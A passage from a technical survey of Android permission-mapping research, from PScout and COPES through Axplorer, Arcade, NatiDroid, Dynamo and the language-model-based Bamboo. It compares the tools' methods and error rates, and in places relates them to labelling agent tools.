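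It is unclear how many developers requested permissions before they needed them. Across 237 apps, Wei and colleagues counted 857 additions of permissions and 183 deletions, and changes in Android explained under 3% of each. So developers often added permissions later, even though doing so interrupted automatic updates. If most had requested them in advance, there should have been fewer additions.

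Permission groups have since weakened the incentive to request permissions before they are needed, because once a user has approved a group, an app can add other permissions from it without a new prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examined 2,244,575 apps with more than one version in AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, and found that 17% had gained permissions this way. Permissions in other groups still need the user's approval.

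### Were developers trying to request less?

Felt and colleagues found few extra permissions per app and inferred that developers were trying to follow least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. If developers had requested permissions indiscriminately, many apps would have had many extra permissions.

Some of the mistakes support this inference. A developer gains nothing by requesting a permission that Android has abolished or always refuses, so those requests probably come from confusion or neglect rather than a plan to collect data.

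The figures are good evidence against wholesale over-requesting, but they don't distinguish developers who cared about least privilege from those who didn't. A developer who doesn't care about it, and simply adds permissions until the app works, may easily end up with just one too many.

Some later evidence points to neglect. *Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps* found that permission-related issues could last several years before anyone fixed them. Regular contributors to a project introduced and fixed as many issues per code change as newcomers did, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the project was not the main cause.

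Wei and colleagues used the same tool as Felt and colleagues, Stowaway, but took a harsher view, describing over-privileged apps as a sign of "at best, carelessness, and, at worst, greed or malice". Stowaway can't settle this disagreement because it compares an app's manifest with its code, which doesn't show why the developer requested a permission. A request left over from a deleted feature looks the same as one added for a future update. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the developer or study the project's history.

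Over-privilege is also a poor test for malice, because an app can need a permission to do something the user wouldn't want. An app that sends the user's contacts to a stranger may use every permission it requests, so even with a perfect permission map, an analysis would find no unneeded ones.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Liao and Xing (2026) found a lower rate among very popular apps. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, they analyzed 9,875 apps with at least ten million downloads each and flagged 1,952 (19.8%) for declaring unneeded permissions. The flagged apps had 3,497 such declarations, an average of 1.8 each.

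The true rate might be lower still. Two researchers checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed 77% of them, which would reduce the rate from 19.8% to about 15%. Liao and Xing blame the false warnings mainly on incomplete and outdated permission maps, including PScout's. They didn't measure how many over-privileged apps they missed, so the 15% figure doesn't account for those. They also failed to analyze 31% of the apps they started with, mostly because large apps exceeded a ten-minute limit.

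The apparent halving of over-privilege since 2011 may reflect changes in the sample, the map and Android itself, and apps with ten million downloads may have unusually careful developers. Some old mistakes persist. Of the flagged apps, 248 still declared BROADCAST_STICKY, which Android deprecated in version 5.0. Nearly a third of all the unneeded declarations were for privileged or system-level permissions, which most apps can't obtain.

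Another tool gave very different results. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) reports that around 90 shopping apps declared 157 different permissions, of which 146 were unused, for a total of 1,169 unneeded declarations, or about a dozen per app. The tool also found that each app's code used, on average, nearly eight permissions that the manifest did not declare. Working apps are unlikely to lack eight permissions they need, so in many cases the tool's permission lookup was probably wrong, or the relevant code was in libraries and never ran.

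Developers now also get bad advice about permissions from the language models that write their code. Liao and Xing gave 30 descriptions of Android apps to each of three models from 2025 and to the coding tool Cursor. Each of the four produced two to five cases of unneeded permissions. When Liao and Xing added their own privacy guidelines to the prompts, they found none. They had derived the guidelines from the same kinds of problems that their analysis looked for, so the result shows that the models could follow explicit rules about permissions, but not that they would avoid problems the rules didn't cover.

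## 2012 to 2014: PScout and COPES derive the map from framework code

Testing Android's functions took a lot of manual work, and much of it had to be repeated for each new version. In 2012, two groups derived the map from the framework's code without running it. Au and colleagues at the University of Toronto built PScout, and Bartel and colleagues, most of them at the University of Luxembourg, built COPES. Both tools build a call graph of the framework and search it for paths between the functions apps can call and the permission checks. This search can find checks that Stowaway's tests missed, but it can also follow paths that can't occur when the code runs, which adds false entries to the map.

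### Turning three kinds of check into one

PScout starts by finding the places where the framework requires a permission. In their conference slides, Au and colleagues define a permission check as a point in the system's execution after which the calling app must have the permission. This definition includes explicit calls to checkPermission, sending or receiving a protected intent, and opening a protected content provider. PScout records each of these as a place in the code labeled with a permission, so the later search can treat them alike.

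PScout finds explicit checks by searching the code for permission names, which appear as text. The code usually passes the name straight to checkPermission. If it stores the name in a variable first, PScout follows the variable to see whether it ends up in a check. In a few cases the name went somewhere else, such as a query about whether a service lists a permission. Au and colleagues reviewed those cases by hand and found no checks.

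Intents have a text label called an action string. PScout builds a table of action strings and the permissions they require. It takes these from Android's manifest files and from framework code that specifies a permission when sending an intent or registering to receive one. PScout then records a permission check wherever the framework sends or registers to receive an intent in the table.

PScout handles content providers in much the same way, with a table of addresses. Most of the entries come from the manifests, but some providers check permissions in their own code. For those, it searches backward from the check to the provider's access functions and adds the provider's address to the table. It then records a check wherever the framework uses a listed address to access a provider.

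In Android 2.2, PScout found 229 explicit checks, 42 intent operations and 916 content provider operations that needed permissions. A tool that looked only for calls to checkPermission would have started from about a fifth of these.

### Building the call graph

PScout next has to work out which functions can call which others. In Java, the text of a call doesn't always show which function will run. A subclass can replace a function that it inherits from its parent class, and a variable declared with the parent class can hold an object of any subclass. The version that runs depends on which object the variable holds when the call happens.

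PScout uses class hierarchy analysis, which looks only at a variable's declared class and assumes the variable could hold an object of any subclass. For every version of the function the hierarchy allows, PScout adds an edge to the call graph, which is a link from caller to callee. If a subclass doesn't define its own version, the edge goes to the version it inherits from its nearest ancestor.

Dean, Grove and Chambers, in *Optimization of Object-Oriented Programs Using Static Class Hierarchy Analysis*, presented class hierarchy analysis as a way for compilers to speed up programs. If the hierarchy allows only one version of a function, the compiler can call it directly instead of choosing a version at run time. An unnecessary edge in the call graph can make the compiler miss this optimization, but in a permission map it can produce a false mapping.

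Apps call system services through Binder, Android's mechanism for calls between processes. Every Binder call passes through the same few generic functions, so a simple call graph would connect every caller to every service. Android generates the code on both sides of each call from a file that describes the service's interface. PScout reads these files to connect each calling function directly to its counterpart in the service.

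Services also accept messages through handlers, and a message often contains a number that selects the function to run. PScout works backward through the sender's code to find the possible numbers, then adds edges only to the matching functions. For Android 2.2, the finished graph had over a million edges.

### Searching backward from the checks

PScout then starts at each check and follows the edges backward, from callee to caller. When it reaches a function that apps can call, it adds that function and the permission to the map. It keeps only paths that cross from one process to another, because the protected resources are in system services that apps can't call directly. In the notation introduced earlier:

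M(c) = {p : the call graph has a path from c to a check for p}

To see how this works and how it goes wrong, suppose a system service offers apps two functions, listContacts() and showTime(). Both get their data from a class named Source, which has two subclasses, ContactSource and ClockSource.

| Function | What its code does |
|---|---|
| listContacts() | Puts a new ContactSource in a variable of class Source, then calls read() on it |
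| showTime() | Puts a new ClockSource in a variable of class Source, then calls read() on it |
| ContactSource.read() | Checks READ_CONTACTS, then reads the address book |
| ClockSource.read() | Reads the clock |

Both variables are declared as Source, so class hierarchy analysis draws an edge from each of the first two functions to both versions of read(). The only check is in ContactSource.read(). Searching backward from that check, PScout reaches listContacts() and correctly maps it to READ_CONTACTS. It also follows an impossible path to showTime() and wrongly maps it to the same permission, although showTime() never touches the address book.

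PScout also ignores branch conditions, so it can follow a path that requires the same condition to be true at one point and false at another.

### Where the search stops

Some paths lead to a check that has no effect on the app. A service often has to do things that its caller has no permission to do, so it can call clearCallingIdentity first and restoreCallingIdentity when it has finished. According to Xamarin's *Binder.ClearCallingIdentity Method*, a reference page based on Android's own documentation, checks after the first call apply to the local process instead of the one that made the original call. Checks between the two calls succeed whatever permissions the app has, so PScout stops its backward search when it reaches a function that the service calls between them.

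Android's programmers can forget to clear the caller's identity. Dresner (2021) describes one such bug in *Clear caller identity in doesPackageHaveCallingUid helper method*, a change to Android's source code. The helper checked the caller's permission when it should have used the system's privileges, so some legitimate calls failed. An accurate permission map of that version would have had to include this unintended requirement.

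COPES uses the same rule. Bartel and colleagues wrote in 2012 that it significantly reduced the number of permissions their tool inferred, but when they measured its effect in 2014, switching it off enlarged the permission sets of only two functions. One of them, requestRouteToHost, gained CONNECTIVITY_INTERNAL, which it doesn't need according to the documentation.

PScout also stops tracing at the general ContentProvider class, because code that uses any provider passes through it. Continuing would link all that code to the permissions of every provider. Instead, PScout works out the address of the provider the trace came from and records a new check for that address.

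The last rule concerns parent classes. After reaching the function that creates a WebView, the component that displays web pages, PScout ignores calls to the corresponding function of WebView's parent class, ViewGroup. Otherwise, code that creates other screen elements might seem to need WebView's permissions.

Each new provider check gives PScout another place to search from, so it repeats the search until the number of checks stops growing. In practice, this takes two passes. The instructions for the released code, reproduced in the open-source software catalog Ecosyste.ms, call the second pass "final" and include no step to test whether a third would add anything. Analyzing Android 4.0 took 33 hours on a desktop computer, nearly all of it spent extracting information from the compiled classes.

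### Seventeen thousand mappings

For Android 2.2, PScout produced 17,218 mappings, compared with Stowaway's 1,259. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because PScout's figure is the number of function-permission pairs, while Stowaway's is the number of functions.

Only 467 of PScout's mappings, or 2.7%, are for functions that appear in Android's public reference, and the rest are for internal functions. The reference gave permissions for just 78 functions.

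Inheritance also inflates the total, because PScout counts an inherited function separately for each subclass. In Android 4.0, SET_WALLPAPER has 1,466 mappings, but all of those functions pass through a single check. They belong to the Context class, which has 394 subclasses.

Apps rarely use the internal functions. The 1,260 apps that Au and colleagues examined called 13,811 different functions, of which 158 were undocumented. This helps explain why switching between PScout's map and Stowaway's barely changed how many apps appeared over-privileged.

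PScout's more important advantage was that it could map a new Android version without more manual testing. Au and colleagues ran it on four versions and found that nine existing functions gained a permission requirement between Android 2.2 and 2.3, 31 between 2.3 and 3.2, and 48 between 3.2 and 4.0.

The changes were often accidental. The function startDiscovery, which searches for nearby Bluetooth devices, needed only BLUETOOTH_ADMIN in Android 2.2. In 2.3, a programmer added a call to getState so that the function would stop early if Bluetooth was off. Since getState needs BLUETOOTH, startDiscovery now needed both permissions, although it did the same job as before.

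Many people used the results. The University of Toronto's project page gives a total of more than 60,000 downloads for the mappings.

### At most 7% incorrect?

Au and colleagues wanted to measure PScout's completeness (the share of real mappings it finds) and its soundness (the share of its mappings that are correct). They counted a mapping as correct if at least one possible call to the function needs the permission. Both measures require ground truth, an independent record of which permissions each function needs, and none existed. The documentation covered few functions, Stowaway's tests were incomplete, and developers' manifests contained the mistakes a map should help find.

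Proving that a mapping is false is especially hard. A single security exception confirms that a function can require a permission, but a researcher must rule out every combination of arguments and system states to show that it never does.

Au and colleagues therefore estimated soundness from the manifests of the 1,260 apps. They looked up each app's calls in PScout's map and noted any permissions the developer had not declared. The apps used 292 mappings, and for 31 of these, no app that called the function had declared the permission.

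They then removed seven mappings that Stowaway had confirmed by running the function. After reading some of the relevant code, they removed four more, including three whose functions required a permission only in certain internal states. This left 20 of the 292, or 7%, which they called an upper bound on the share of incorrect mappings.

The 292 mappings are less than 2% of the map, and they are not a random sample. Au and colleagues report that the apps called 292 functions needing permissions, 22 of them undocumented. If these are the same 292, as seems likely, the test covered 270 of the 467 documented mappings (58%) but only 22 of the other 16,751 (0.1%). The test therefore provides reasonable evidence about the functions that ordinary apps use, but almost none about the rest.

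The test is also lenient. A mapping passes if a single app that calls the function declares the permission, even if the app needs it for something else. Suppose that a mapping is false, that n apps call the function, and that each has a chance q of declaring the permission for another reason. If the apps are independent, the false mapping passes with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10% and there are 20 apps, this is 88%. For INTERNET, which about 95% of the apps in Stevens and colleagues' sample requested, a single app will usually be enough. So 7% is not an upper bound, even for the 292 mappings.

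The test can also reject correct mappings. Seven (4%) of the 194 Stowaway mappings that the apps exercised failed it, although each came from a run in which Android checked the permission.

PScout's map listed at least one undeclared permission for 1,072 of the 1,260 apps (85%). Few working apps can have lacked a permission they needed, so most of these listings were probably wrong. Stowaway's map listed undeclared permissions for 924 apps (73%), so impossible paths in PScout's call graph can't be the main cause of these errors.

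A permission map with few wrong entries can still produce errors for most apps. A mapping counts as correct if some call to the function needs the permission, but a particular app may never make such a call. The set of permissions an app is said to require also combines those of every function it uses, so a single overly broad entry can add a permission the app doesn't need. A lookup table that labeled each agent tool with the most severe consequence class of any function it calls would have the same weakness. It could give many tools labels that are too severe even if nearly every entry were correct.

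### Standard analysis fails on Android

COPES looks only for explicit checks in Android's Java services. In its map of Android 2.2, 9,562 of 126,660 functions had at least one permission. Those functions had a median of two permissions and a maximum of 50. Bartel and colleagues explain that the permissions needed by the functions with 50 depend heavily on how the functions are used, and that developers who use them declare only a few.

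They describe such cases as rare, but very long lists appear to have been common. The map contains 137,408 function-permission pairs, an average of 14 for each function that needs any permission. Because the median is two, the half of the functions with the longest lists must average at least 26 permissions each. These results came from an analysis that Bartel and colleagues had already adapted to Android.

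The results were much worse without those adaptations. For their 2014 paper, Bartel and colleagues ran the standard class hierarchy analysis on Android 4.0.1 using Soot, a Java analysis toolkit that PScout also used. The analysis took more than a week, and over a third of the 50,029 functions appeared to need more than 100 permissions each.

Bartel and colleagues attribute these long lists to the many subclasses of Android's core classes, such as Service and Activity. Class hierarchy analysis assumes that code using one of these classes may call any of its subclasses. Binder makes the problem worse, because the standard analysis can't determine which service function a call selects and so connects the call to every function of every service.

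Bartel and colleagues also tried Spark, a more precise analysis in Soot that tracks which objects each variable can hold. Ryder (2003), in *Dimensions of Precision in Reference Analysis of Object-oriented Programming Languages*, compares the two approaches on a short program. The program declares a variable of class B, which has subclasses C and D, but assigns it only B and C objects. Class hierarchy analysis allows for all three classes, while an analysis like Spark rules out D.

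In the example with the contacts and the clock, Spark would remove the false mapping because showTime() creates only a ClockSource. But Bartel and colleagues ran Spark in a mode that merges all calls to the same function. If listContacts() and showTime() both passed their objects to a fifth function, load(), which then called read(), the analysis would show that load() could receive either kind of object, and the false mapping would return.

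Unmodified Spark had the opposite problem to class hierarchy analysis and discarded 96% of the functions. It ignores a call if it can't find an object that the program could call the function on. Ordinary programs create their objects after starting in a main function, but a framework has no main function, and Android creates its services while the phone is booting. So Spark kept only static functions, which don't need an object.

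Bartel and colleagues fixed these problems one at a time.

| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| The call graph shows that a check happens, but not for which permission | Trace the text that the code passes to the check, which worked in 99% of 1,516 cases |
| Binder connects each call to every service | Connect the call directly to the right service function |
| Some checks apply to the service and not to the app | Discard checks made after the service clears the caller's identity |
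| The framework has no main function | Write an artificial one that calls every function apps can use |
| Spark finds no objects for the calls | Create the arguments, services and other objects in advance |

Class hierarchy analysis remained too imprecise after the fixes. It now finished in minutes, but 34% of the functions still had more than 65 permissions each. Spark did far better: of the 43,427 functions it analyzed, 532 needed a permission, and only three of those needed more than three permissions.

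Spark was still too slow until Bartel and colleagues emptied the functions that manage windows and draw the screen. They assumed that this code never leads to a permission check. If this assumption is wrong anywhere, the map is incomplete.

They then compared the results with PScout's for 468 functions. The two tools found the same number of permissions for 289 functions. Spark found fewer for 176 (38%) and more for three. For exitKeyguardSecurely, which dismisses the lock screen, PScout listed five permissions and Spark listed only DISABLE_KEYGUARD. The documentation and Stowaway's tests support Spark's result, so PScout's other four permissions are probably false mappings. PScout also missed WAKE_LOCK for functions that make the phone vibrate.

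PScout's longer list will sometimes be correct, because Spark missed a permission for setMicrophoneMute, which is checked in C++ code, and Spark's model of Android left out content providers. The 38% is therefore not an error rate for PScout. The comparison counts functions rather than mappings and concerns a later version of Android, but it is still a reason to suspect that 7% is too low.

### Checks that COPES leaves out

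In 2012, Bartel and colleagues counted 115 permissions in Android 2.2 and excluded eight that the kernel enforces, 30 that C++ services check, and eight that content providers check. This left 71 permissions rather than 69 because a few belong to more than one group.

In 2014, Bartel and colleagues described their method as complete for 126 of 134 permissions in the same Android version, excluding only eight that native code checks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier list and with their statement that they had not modeled content providers. PScout covers providers but doesn't detect enforcement in the kernel, and Au and colleagues had to read the C and C++ code by hand for four permissions.

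Bartel and colleagues proposed combining static analysis with testing. Tests find only requirements that really exist, so they give a lower bound on a function's permissions, while static analysis gives an upper bound:

M_test(c) ⊆ M(c) ⊆ M_static(c)

The list of permissions an app needs lies between the two lists, so if they agree, it must match them. In 2012, Bartel and colleagues wrote that agreement would give the exact list. By 2014 they called agreement only a strong suggestion that the list is exact, since static analysis may not model every part of Android.

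The upper bound fails whenever the analysis leaves out a kind of check, as COPES does with the kernel's check for INTERNET. Limits on the search cause the same problem. When Bartel and colleagues compared COPES with Stowaway in 2012, they followed calls to a depth of only ten, so they would have missed a permission check eleven calls down.

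## 2016 to 2025: Later tools find errors and gaps in the maps

PScout's map listed permissions that some functions didn't need, and COPES's map left out checks that Android makes outside its Java services. Between 2016 and 2025, developers built six more tools to address these problems. They found many errors and gaps in the earlier maps, and some in each other's. When two of the tools mapped the same version of Android, the maps matched exactly for fewer than half of the functions listed in either one.

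### Axplorer follows fewer impossible paths

*On Demystifying the Android Application Framework* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2016) introduced Axplorer, which works forward from the functions that apps can call, whereas PScout works backward from the permission checks. Axplorer's starting points are only the public functions of framework classes that apps can reach through Binder.

Axplorer tracks which objects each variable could hold, as does Spark, the analysis that worked best for COPES. It therefore avoids false links such as the one between showTime() and READ_CONTACTS in the earlier example. The extra precision makes the analysis slow. Analyzing one version of Android took between 14 and 126 hours on a server with 32 processor cores, and Axplorer spent about 85% of that time building call graphs.

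Axplorer also follows messages between parts of the framework. For example, Android's Bluetooth service offers enable() and disable(). Each puts a message in a queue with a code, MESSAGE_ENABLE or MESSAGE_DISABLE, and handleMessage() later reads the code and runs the matching branch. An analysis that ignores the code has to treat enable() as if it could trigger any branch, so it collects every permission that any branch checks. Axplorer searches backward from the place where the service sends the message to find the code, then follows only the matching branch.

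Depending on the Android version, 38% to 52% of the functions with a permission check send at least one such message. Axplorer fully resolved about 76% of the sending calls, and most of its failures occurred because it could not identify the handler that would receive the message. PScout also tried to work out message codes, but Backes and colleagues attribute some of its longest permission lists to messages it linked to too many receivers or branches.

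They compared the two maps for Android 4.1.1, looking at the functions in the public documentation.

| Permissions listed for a function | Axplorer | PScout |
|---|---|---|
| One | 314 functions | 365 functions |
| Two | 34 | 46 |
| Three | 4 | 33 |
| Four or more | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 352 | 469 |

PScout listed three or more permissions for 58 functions, and Axplorer did so for four. Backes and colleagues read the code for all of these functions and found none that needs more than three permissions. PScout listed more than three for 25 functions, so those entries must be too long. Its other 33 entries list exactly three and could be right.

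This also casts doubt on PScout's estimate that at most 7% of its mappings were wrong. The 469 functions have 680 mappings in total, and the 25 longest entries together have 49 more than they would at three permissions each. Those 49 surplus mappings are 7.2% of the total, before counting any errors in the shorter entries.

PScout's map has 32,304 mappings for the framework's own functions, while Axplorer's has 1,012. PScout's total covers only normal and dangerous permissions, while Axplorer's also includes those that Android reserves for system software. Much of the difference comes from how the mappings were counted. PScout could list a function up to five times: in the library class that apps use, in the service that does the work, in the interface between them, and in two classes that Android generates to carry the call. It also included internal functions that no app can call. Dividing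 PScout's total by five still leaves about 6,500 mappings, so repeated counting can't explain the whole gap.

Backes and colleagues also looked at where Android checks each permission. Android 4.1.1 checked 22 of 110 permissions in more than one class. The location service checks ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, but so does a telephone service, because its getCellLocation function also reveals the phone's position. Knowing which service handles a resource is therefore not enough to find every function that exposes it.

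### Arcade: permissions that depend on arguments

Like PScout, Axplorer treats every permission a function might check as required. This is wrong for functions that check different permissions for different arguments. In *Precise Android API Protection Mapping*, Aafer, Tao and colleagues give the example of listen(), which tells an app about changes in the phone's state. The app passes a number whose bits specify which changes to report. Axplorer's map for Android 7.1 lists four permissions for this function, but no single kind of change requires all four.

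| What the app asks to hear about | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Cell location | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION |
| Data connection | READ_PHONE_STATE or READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE |
| Both | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION and either of the other two |
| Precise call state | READ_PRECISE_PHONE_STATE |

Aafer and colleagues built Arcade in 2018 to record such conditions. It is path-sensitive, meaning it tracks which conditions lead to which checks. For each function that apps can call, Arcade builds a graph of all the routes through the code. It then removes parts that don't affect access, such as tests for invalid input and the function's actual work. Each remaining route that ends with access granted becomes a set of conditions, for example that the app asked for cell locations and holds ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION. Arcade joins these sets with "or" and simplifies the result, so its map has a logical formula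 for each function instead of a fixed set of permissions.

The formula can also distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". If H is the set of permissions an app holds, the two requirements are:

A and B: {A, B} ⊆ H

A or B: {A, B} ∩ H ≠ ∅

Felt and colleagues had recorded alternative permissions separately in 2011, but PScout and Axplorer put all the permissions for a function into one list, and users of the maps assumed that the function needed every permission listed. When either of two permissions is enough, an app that declares both appears to need both, which hides its over-privilege, and an app that declares only one appears to lack a permission, although it works. The second mistake is probably part of the reason PScout listed at least one undeclared permission for 85% of the apps in its test.

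Whether a function requires a permission can depend on which app calls it. For example, setUidCleartextNetworkPolicy sets whether an app may send unencrypted traffic. An app can change its own setting without a permission, but needs CONNECTIVITY_INTERNAL to change another app's. Arcade's map includes this exception, while Axplorer's lists the permission without conditions.

Across four versions of Android, about 41% of the functions with security checks had conditions that a fixed set of permissions can't express. Many of these conditions separate the users of a shared device and involve permissions that ordinary apps can't obtain, so the problem is probably smaller for ordinary apps.

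To use Arcade's map, an analyst has to find both an app's calls and their arguments. Google's GmsCore app, for example, calls listen() for both cell locations and data connections. Arcade passed these arguments and the formula to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returned two suitable sets of permissions, and Arcade chose the one with the less powerful permissions. If an app computes an argument only while running, Arcade treats it as if it could have any value, which can lead to wrong results.

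Aafer and colleagues tested the effect on 12,043 apps pre-installed on phones from 12 manufacturers. They found an average of 5.7 unneeded permissions per over-privileged app with Axplorer's map and 8.3 with Arcade's. They examined 120 apps by hand and confirmed the extra warnings in 112, but couldn't determine the arguments in the other eight. Pre-installed apps can hold system permissions, which often come with conditions, so this test favors Arcade more than a test on ordinary apps would.

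Arguments matter at least as much for the consequence class of an agent tool. A function that runs a database command may read one row or delete a whole table, depending on the text it receives. A lookup with one label per function would either treat every command as a deletion or under-label some.

### Checks in C and C++

Axplorer and Arcade analyze only Java, but some of Android's services are written in C or C++. *NATIDROID* (Li, Chen et al., 2021) traces what happens when an app opens the camera. The app calls openCamera() in the Java class CameraManager, which passes the request to connectDevice() in the camera service, which is written in C++. Four calls later, the service checks whether the request came from its own process or from an app with the CAMERA permission, and refuses it otherwise.

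A Java-only analysis cannot follow the call into the C++ code, so it finds no permission check. The map therefore has no CAMERA requirement for openCamera(), and apps that request the permission to use the function appear over-privileged.

Li and colleagues built NatiDroid to follow calls from Java into C++. When the C++ code is a separate service, Android gives the functions on both sides the same name, so NatiDroid matches them by name. When the C++ code runs in the same process, it registers a table linking each Java function to a C++ function, and NatiDroid reads that table. It then searches the C++ code for security checks and traces each one back through the Java code to the functions that apps can call.

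This search added 449 functions to the maps for Android 7.0 and produced 464 for Android 8.0. The mapped permissions include CAMERA and RECORD_AUDIO, two of the most sensitive on a phone. Li and colleagues compared 182 randomly chosen mappings with the source code and found no mistakes. The sample came from four similar versions of Android, so it probably included some functions more than once.

They also estimate that, in the worst case, these gaps cause at least one false over-privilege warning for about 71% of apps. Most of the false warnings could come from INTERNET, a permission that nearly every app requests and the Java-only maps lack. Researchers who handle INTERNET separately, as Felt and colleagues did, would get fewer false warnings.

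NatiDroid covers Java functions whose permission checks are in C++. Apps can also contain their own C or C++ code, which calls Android's native functions directly. Even an accurate map of Java functions has no entries for these calls. *Finding the Missing Piece* presents PSGen, a tool by Zhou, Wang and Wu that maps the native functions by analyzing both the framework and the kernel. In Android 9, 10 and 11, PSGen found more than 200 native functions that need at least one permission.

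### Dynamo tests the maps by running Android

Most of these maps came from static analysis, and researchers had no systematic way to check them. Dawoud and Bugiel therefore went back to running Android's functions, as Felt and colleagues had done ten years earlier. Their tool, Dynamo, uses Frida, a toolkit for changing how a program behaves as it runs, so it can test Android without a specially modified build, though it needs a phone with its protections unlocked.

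Dynamo calls a function from an app that has no special permissions. Android's services send their permission checks to one central function, which Dynamo alters to report any permission the app lacks. If one is missing, Dynamo makes Android respond as if the app had it, then repeats the call with the same arguments so that it can pass that check and reach the next one. It repeats this until it finds no more missing permissions. An ordinary test would stop at the first refusal and miss any permissions that the called function requires afterward.

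It then repeats the tests while making the call appear to come from another user of the phone or from a privileged part of Android. Dawoud and Bugiel illustrate this with addClient, a function of Android's accessibility service. Its second argument is a user number, which is 0 for the main user and 10 for a second user.

| Apparent caller | Second argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| App of user 0 | 10 | Refused, INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS missing |
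| App of user 0, with that permission simulated | 10 | Works |
| App of user 10 | 10 | Works without the permission |
| App of user 10 | 0 | Refused |
| Android itself | 10 | Works without the permission |

Dynamo infers from these results that a caller needs the permission only when acting for a different user, and that Android's own processes are exempt. A single test with the argument 0 from the main user would have succeeded without revealing that the function ever checks a permission.

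Dynamo chooses arguments from short lists of values and uses parameter names to narrow the choices. If a parameter is named packageName, Dynamo tries app names instead of arbitrary text. This made testing at least five times faster without changing the results, but the method still depends on someone having put useful values in the lists.

### Where Dynamo and Arcade disagree

Dawoud and Bugiel ran Dynamo on Android 6.0.1, the version for which Arcade had a published map. After four weeks on two phones and four emulators, Dynamo had tested 2,057 functions and found security checks in 1,294. Arcade had analyzed 4,189 functions, and its published map listed 1,198. The two maps had 951 functions in common.

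For 724 of the 951 functions (76.1%), both maps gave the same conditions. For 101 (10.6%), Dynamo found checks that were missing from Arcade's map. The entries for the other 126 conflicted in other ways. After reading the code, Dawoud and Bugiel concluded that Arcade's entries were incorrect for 30 functions (3.1%) and that Dynamo had missed something in 73. They couldn't settle the remaining 23.

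The 724 matches are the strongest evidence so far that a permission map can be right, because two methods with different weaknesses produced the same entries. However, about 90% of the matching entries are simple cases with only one or two routes to access, so the matches are weaker evidence that a map is right about functions with complicated conditions.

The maps look much less alike when the comparison includes functions that only one tool found. Of the 1,541 functions in the two maps combined, 343 appear only in Dynamo's and 247 only in Arcade's.

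| Functions in either map | Number | Share of 1,541 |
|---|---|---|
| In both, with identical conditions | 724 | 47% |
| In both, with extra checks found by Dynamo | 101 | 7% |
| In both, with other conflicts | 126 | 8% |
| Only in Dynamo's map | 343 | 22% |
| Only in Arcade's map | 247 | 16% |

Dynamo's map contains 84% of the combined list, and Arcade's contains 78%. These figures don't measure completeness, because the combined list leaves out every function that both tools missed and also contains mistakes. For instance, Dawoud and Bugiel found that three of the functions listed only by Arcade have no protection.

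The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many protected functions both maps missed. Arcade's map includes 951 of Dynamo's 1,294 functions, or 73%. If Arcade also found 73% of all protected functions, there would be about 1,630 in total, and about 90 would be in neither map. This assumes that the two tools find functions independently of each other. If the same functions are hard for both tools to find, the true number missed is higher.

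About 65% of the functions missing from Arcade's map belonged to services such as Wi-Fi and Telecom, whose files the developers had left out of the analysis. Of the 247 functions missing from Dynamo's map, 131 belonged to services that an app can reach only through another service. Dynamo missed them because it looked only in Android's central directory of services. Another 113 were missing because its tests covered too little of the code or hadn't made another call that the function depended on.

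Other gaps arose because Arcade, like PScout and COPES, ignores checks that a service makes after clearing the caller's identity. In getScanResults, which returns nearby Wi-Fi networks, the service saves the calling app's ID, clears the caller's identity, and then checks whether the app with the saved ID has ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION. Arcade therefore missed this check.

Arcade also lost some permissions when one service called another and removed some checks while simplifying its graphs. Of its 30 incorrect entries, 13 listed permissions that Android doesn't enforce for those functions, and 17 listed the wrong permissions. Aafer and colleagues attributed those 17 to mistakes in working out the permission's name.

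After seeing the comparison, Arcade's developers released a new map with information on 217 more functions, of which Dynamo had already found 182. With the new map included, the combined list has 1,576 functions, Arcade's share rises to 90%, and Dynamo's falls to 82%. Because one update reversed the order of the two tools, neither set of percentages shows whether static or dynamic analysis is better in general.

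Even an accurate list of checks doesn't always show which permissions an app needs. Dawoud and Bugiel found functions that check for a permission but don't refuse the call if the app lacks it. Some return less data, some return a default or made-up value, and some stop without reporting an error. An app can call such a function without the permission, but may not get the result it needs.

Researchers also found that Android sometimes protects the same information in one place and not in another. In Android 10, the function isTrustUsuallyManaged required a system permission to reveal whether a user had set up trust agents, which can keep a phone unlocked. Another function, getBoolean, returned the same value without any check if the caller supplied the right name. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. An accurate permission map made before the fix would have shown that getBoolean needed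 no permission, because a map records only the checks that exist, even when one is missing. A consequence label based on that map would have understated what getBoolean could reveal.

### Bamboo asks a language model

*Bamboo* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that gives Android's code to a language model one function at a time. Developers have since used language models to label MCP servers too, so it matters whether Bamboo's results show that such a model can judge code accurately.

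Bamboo first extracts functions from Android's source code. It uses a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, and searches for typical keywords to catch functions the parser can't read. This produced 9,406 functions for Android 6 and 15,397 for Android 10.

In the next phase, the language model GPT-4o mini reads each function and any comments in two roles. As a "permission detector", it looks for direct signs of a permission, such as a function named hasLocationPermission. As a "permission analyst", it infers from what the function does whether it would need a permission. For example, a function that checks whether GPS is on may need a location permission even if its code never mentions one. The prompts include a few examples with correct answers. Processing one version of Android took about 25 hours and cost about $50.

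Bamboo then tests the model's answers. A language model writes or adapts a small program that calls the function, and a second model checks the program and flags what needs correcting. People sometimes have to repair it. Bamboo runs the program on an emulated phone without granting it the permission, and looks for an error message that names the permission.

| Android version | Bamboo: functions needing permissions, of those examined | Earlier tools |
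|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,234 of 9,406 | Arcade: 1,198 of 4,189; Dynamo: 1,294 of 2,057 |
| 7 | 3,552 of 11,875 | Arcade: 1,776 of 5,073 |
| 10 | 4,576 of 15,397 | Dynamo: 2,537 of 3,579 |

Hu and colleagues conclude from these counts that Bamboo outperforms the earlier tools, but the counts measure the size of each map, not its accuracy. A tool that marked every function as needing a permission would have the highest count. Hu and colleagues don't report what share of Bamboo's entries are correct or how many of the model's answers failed the tests.

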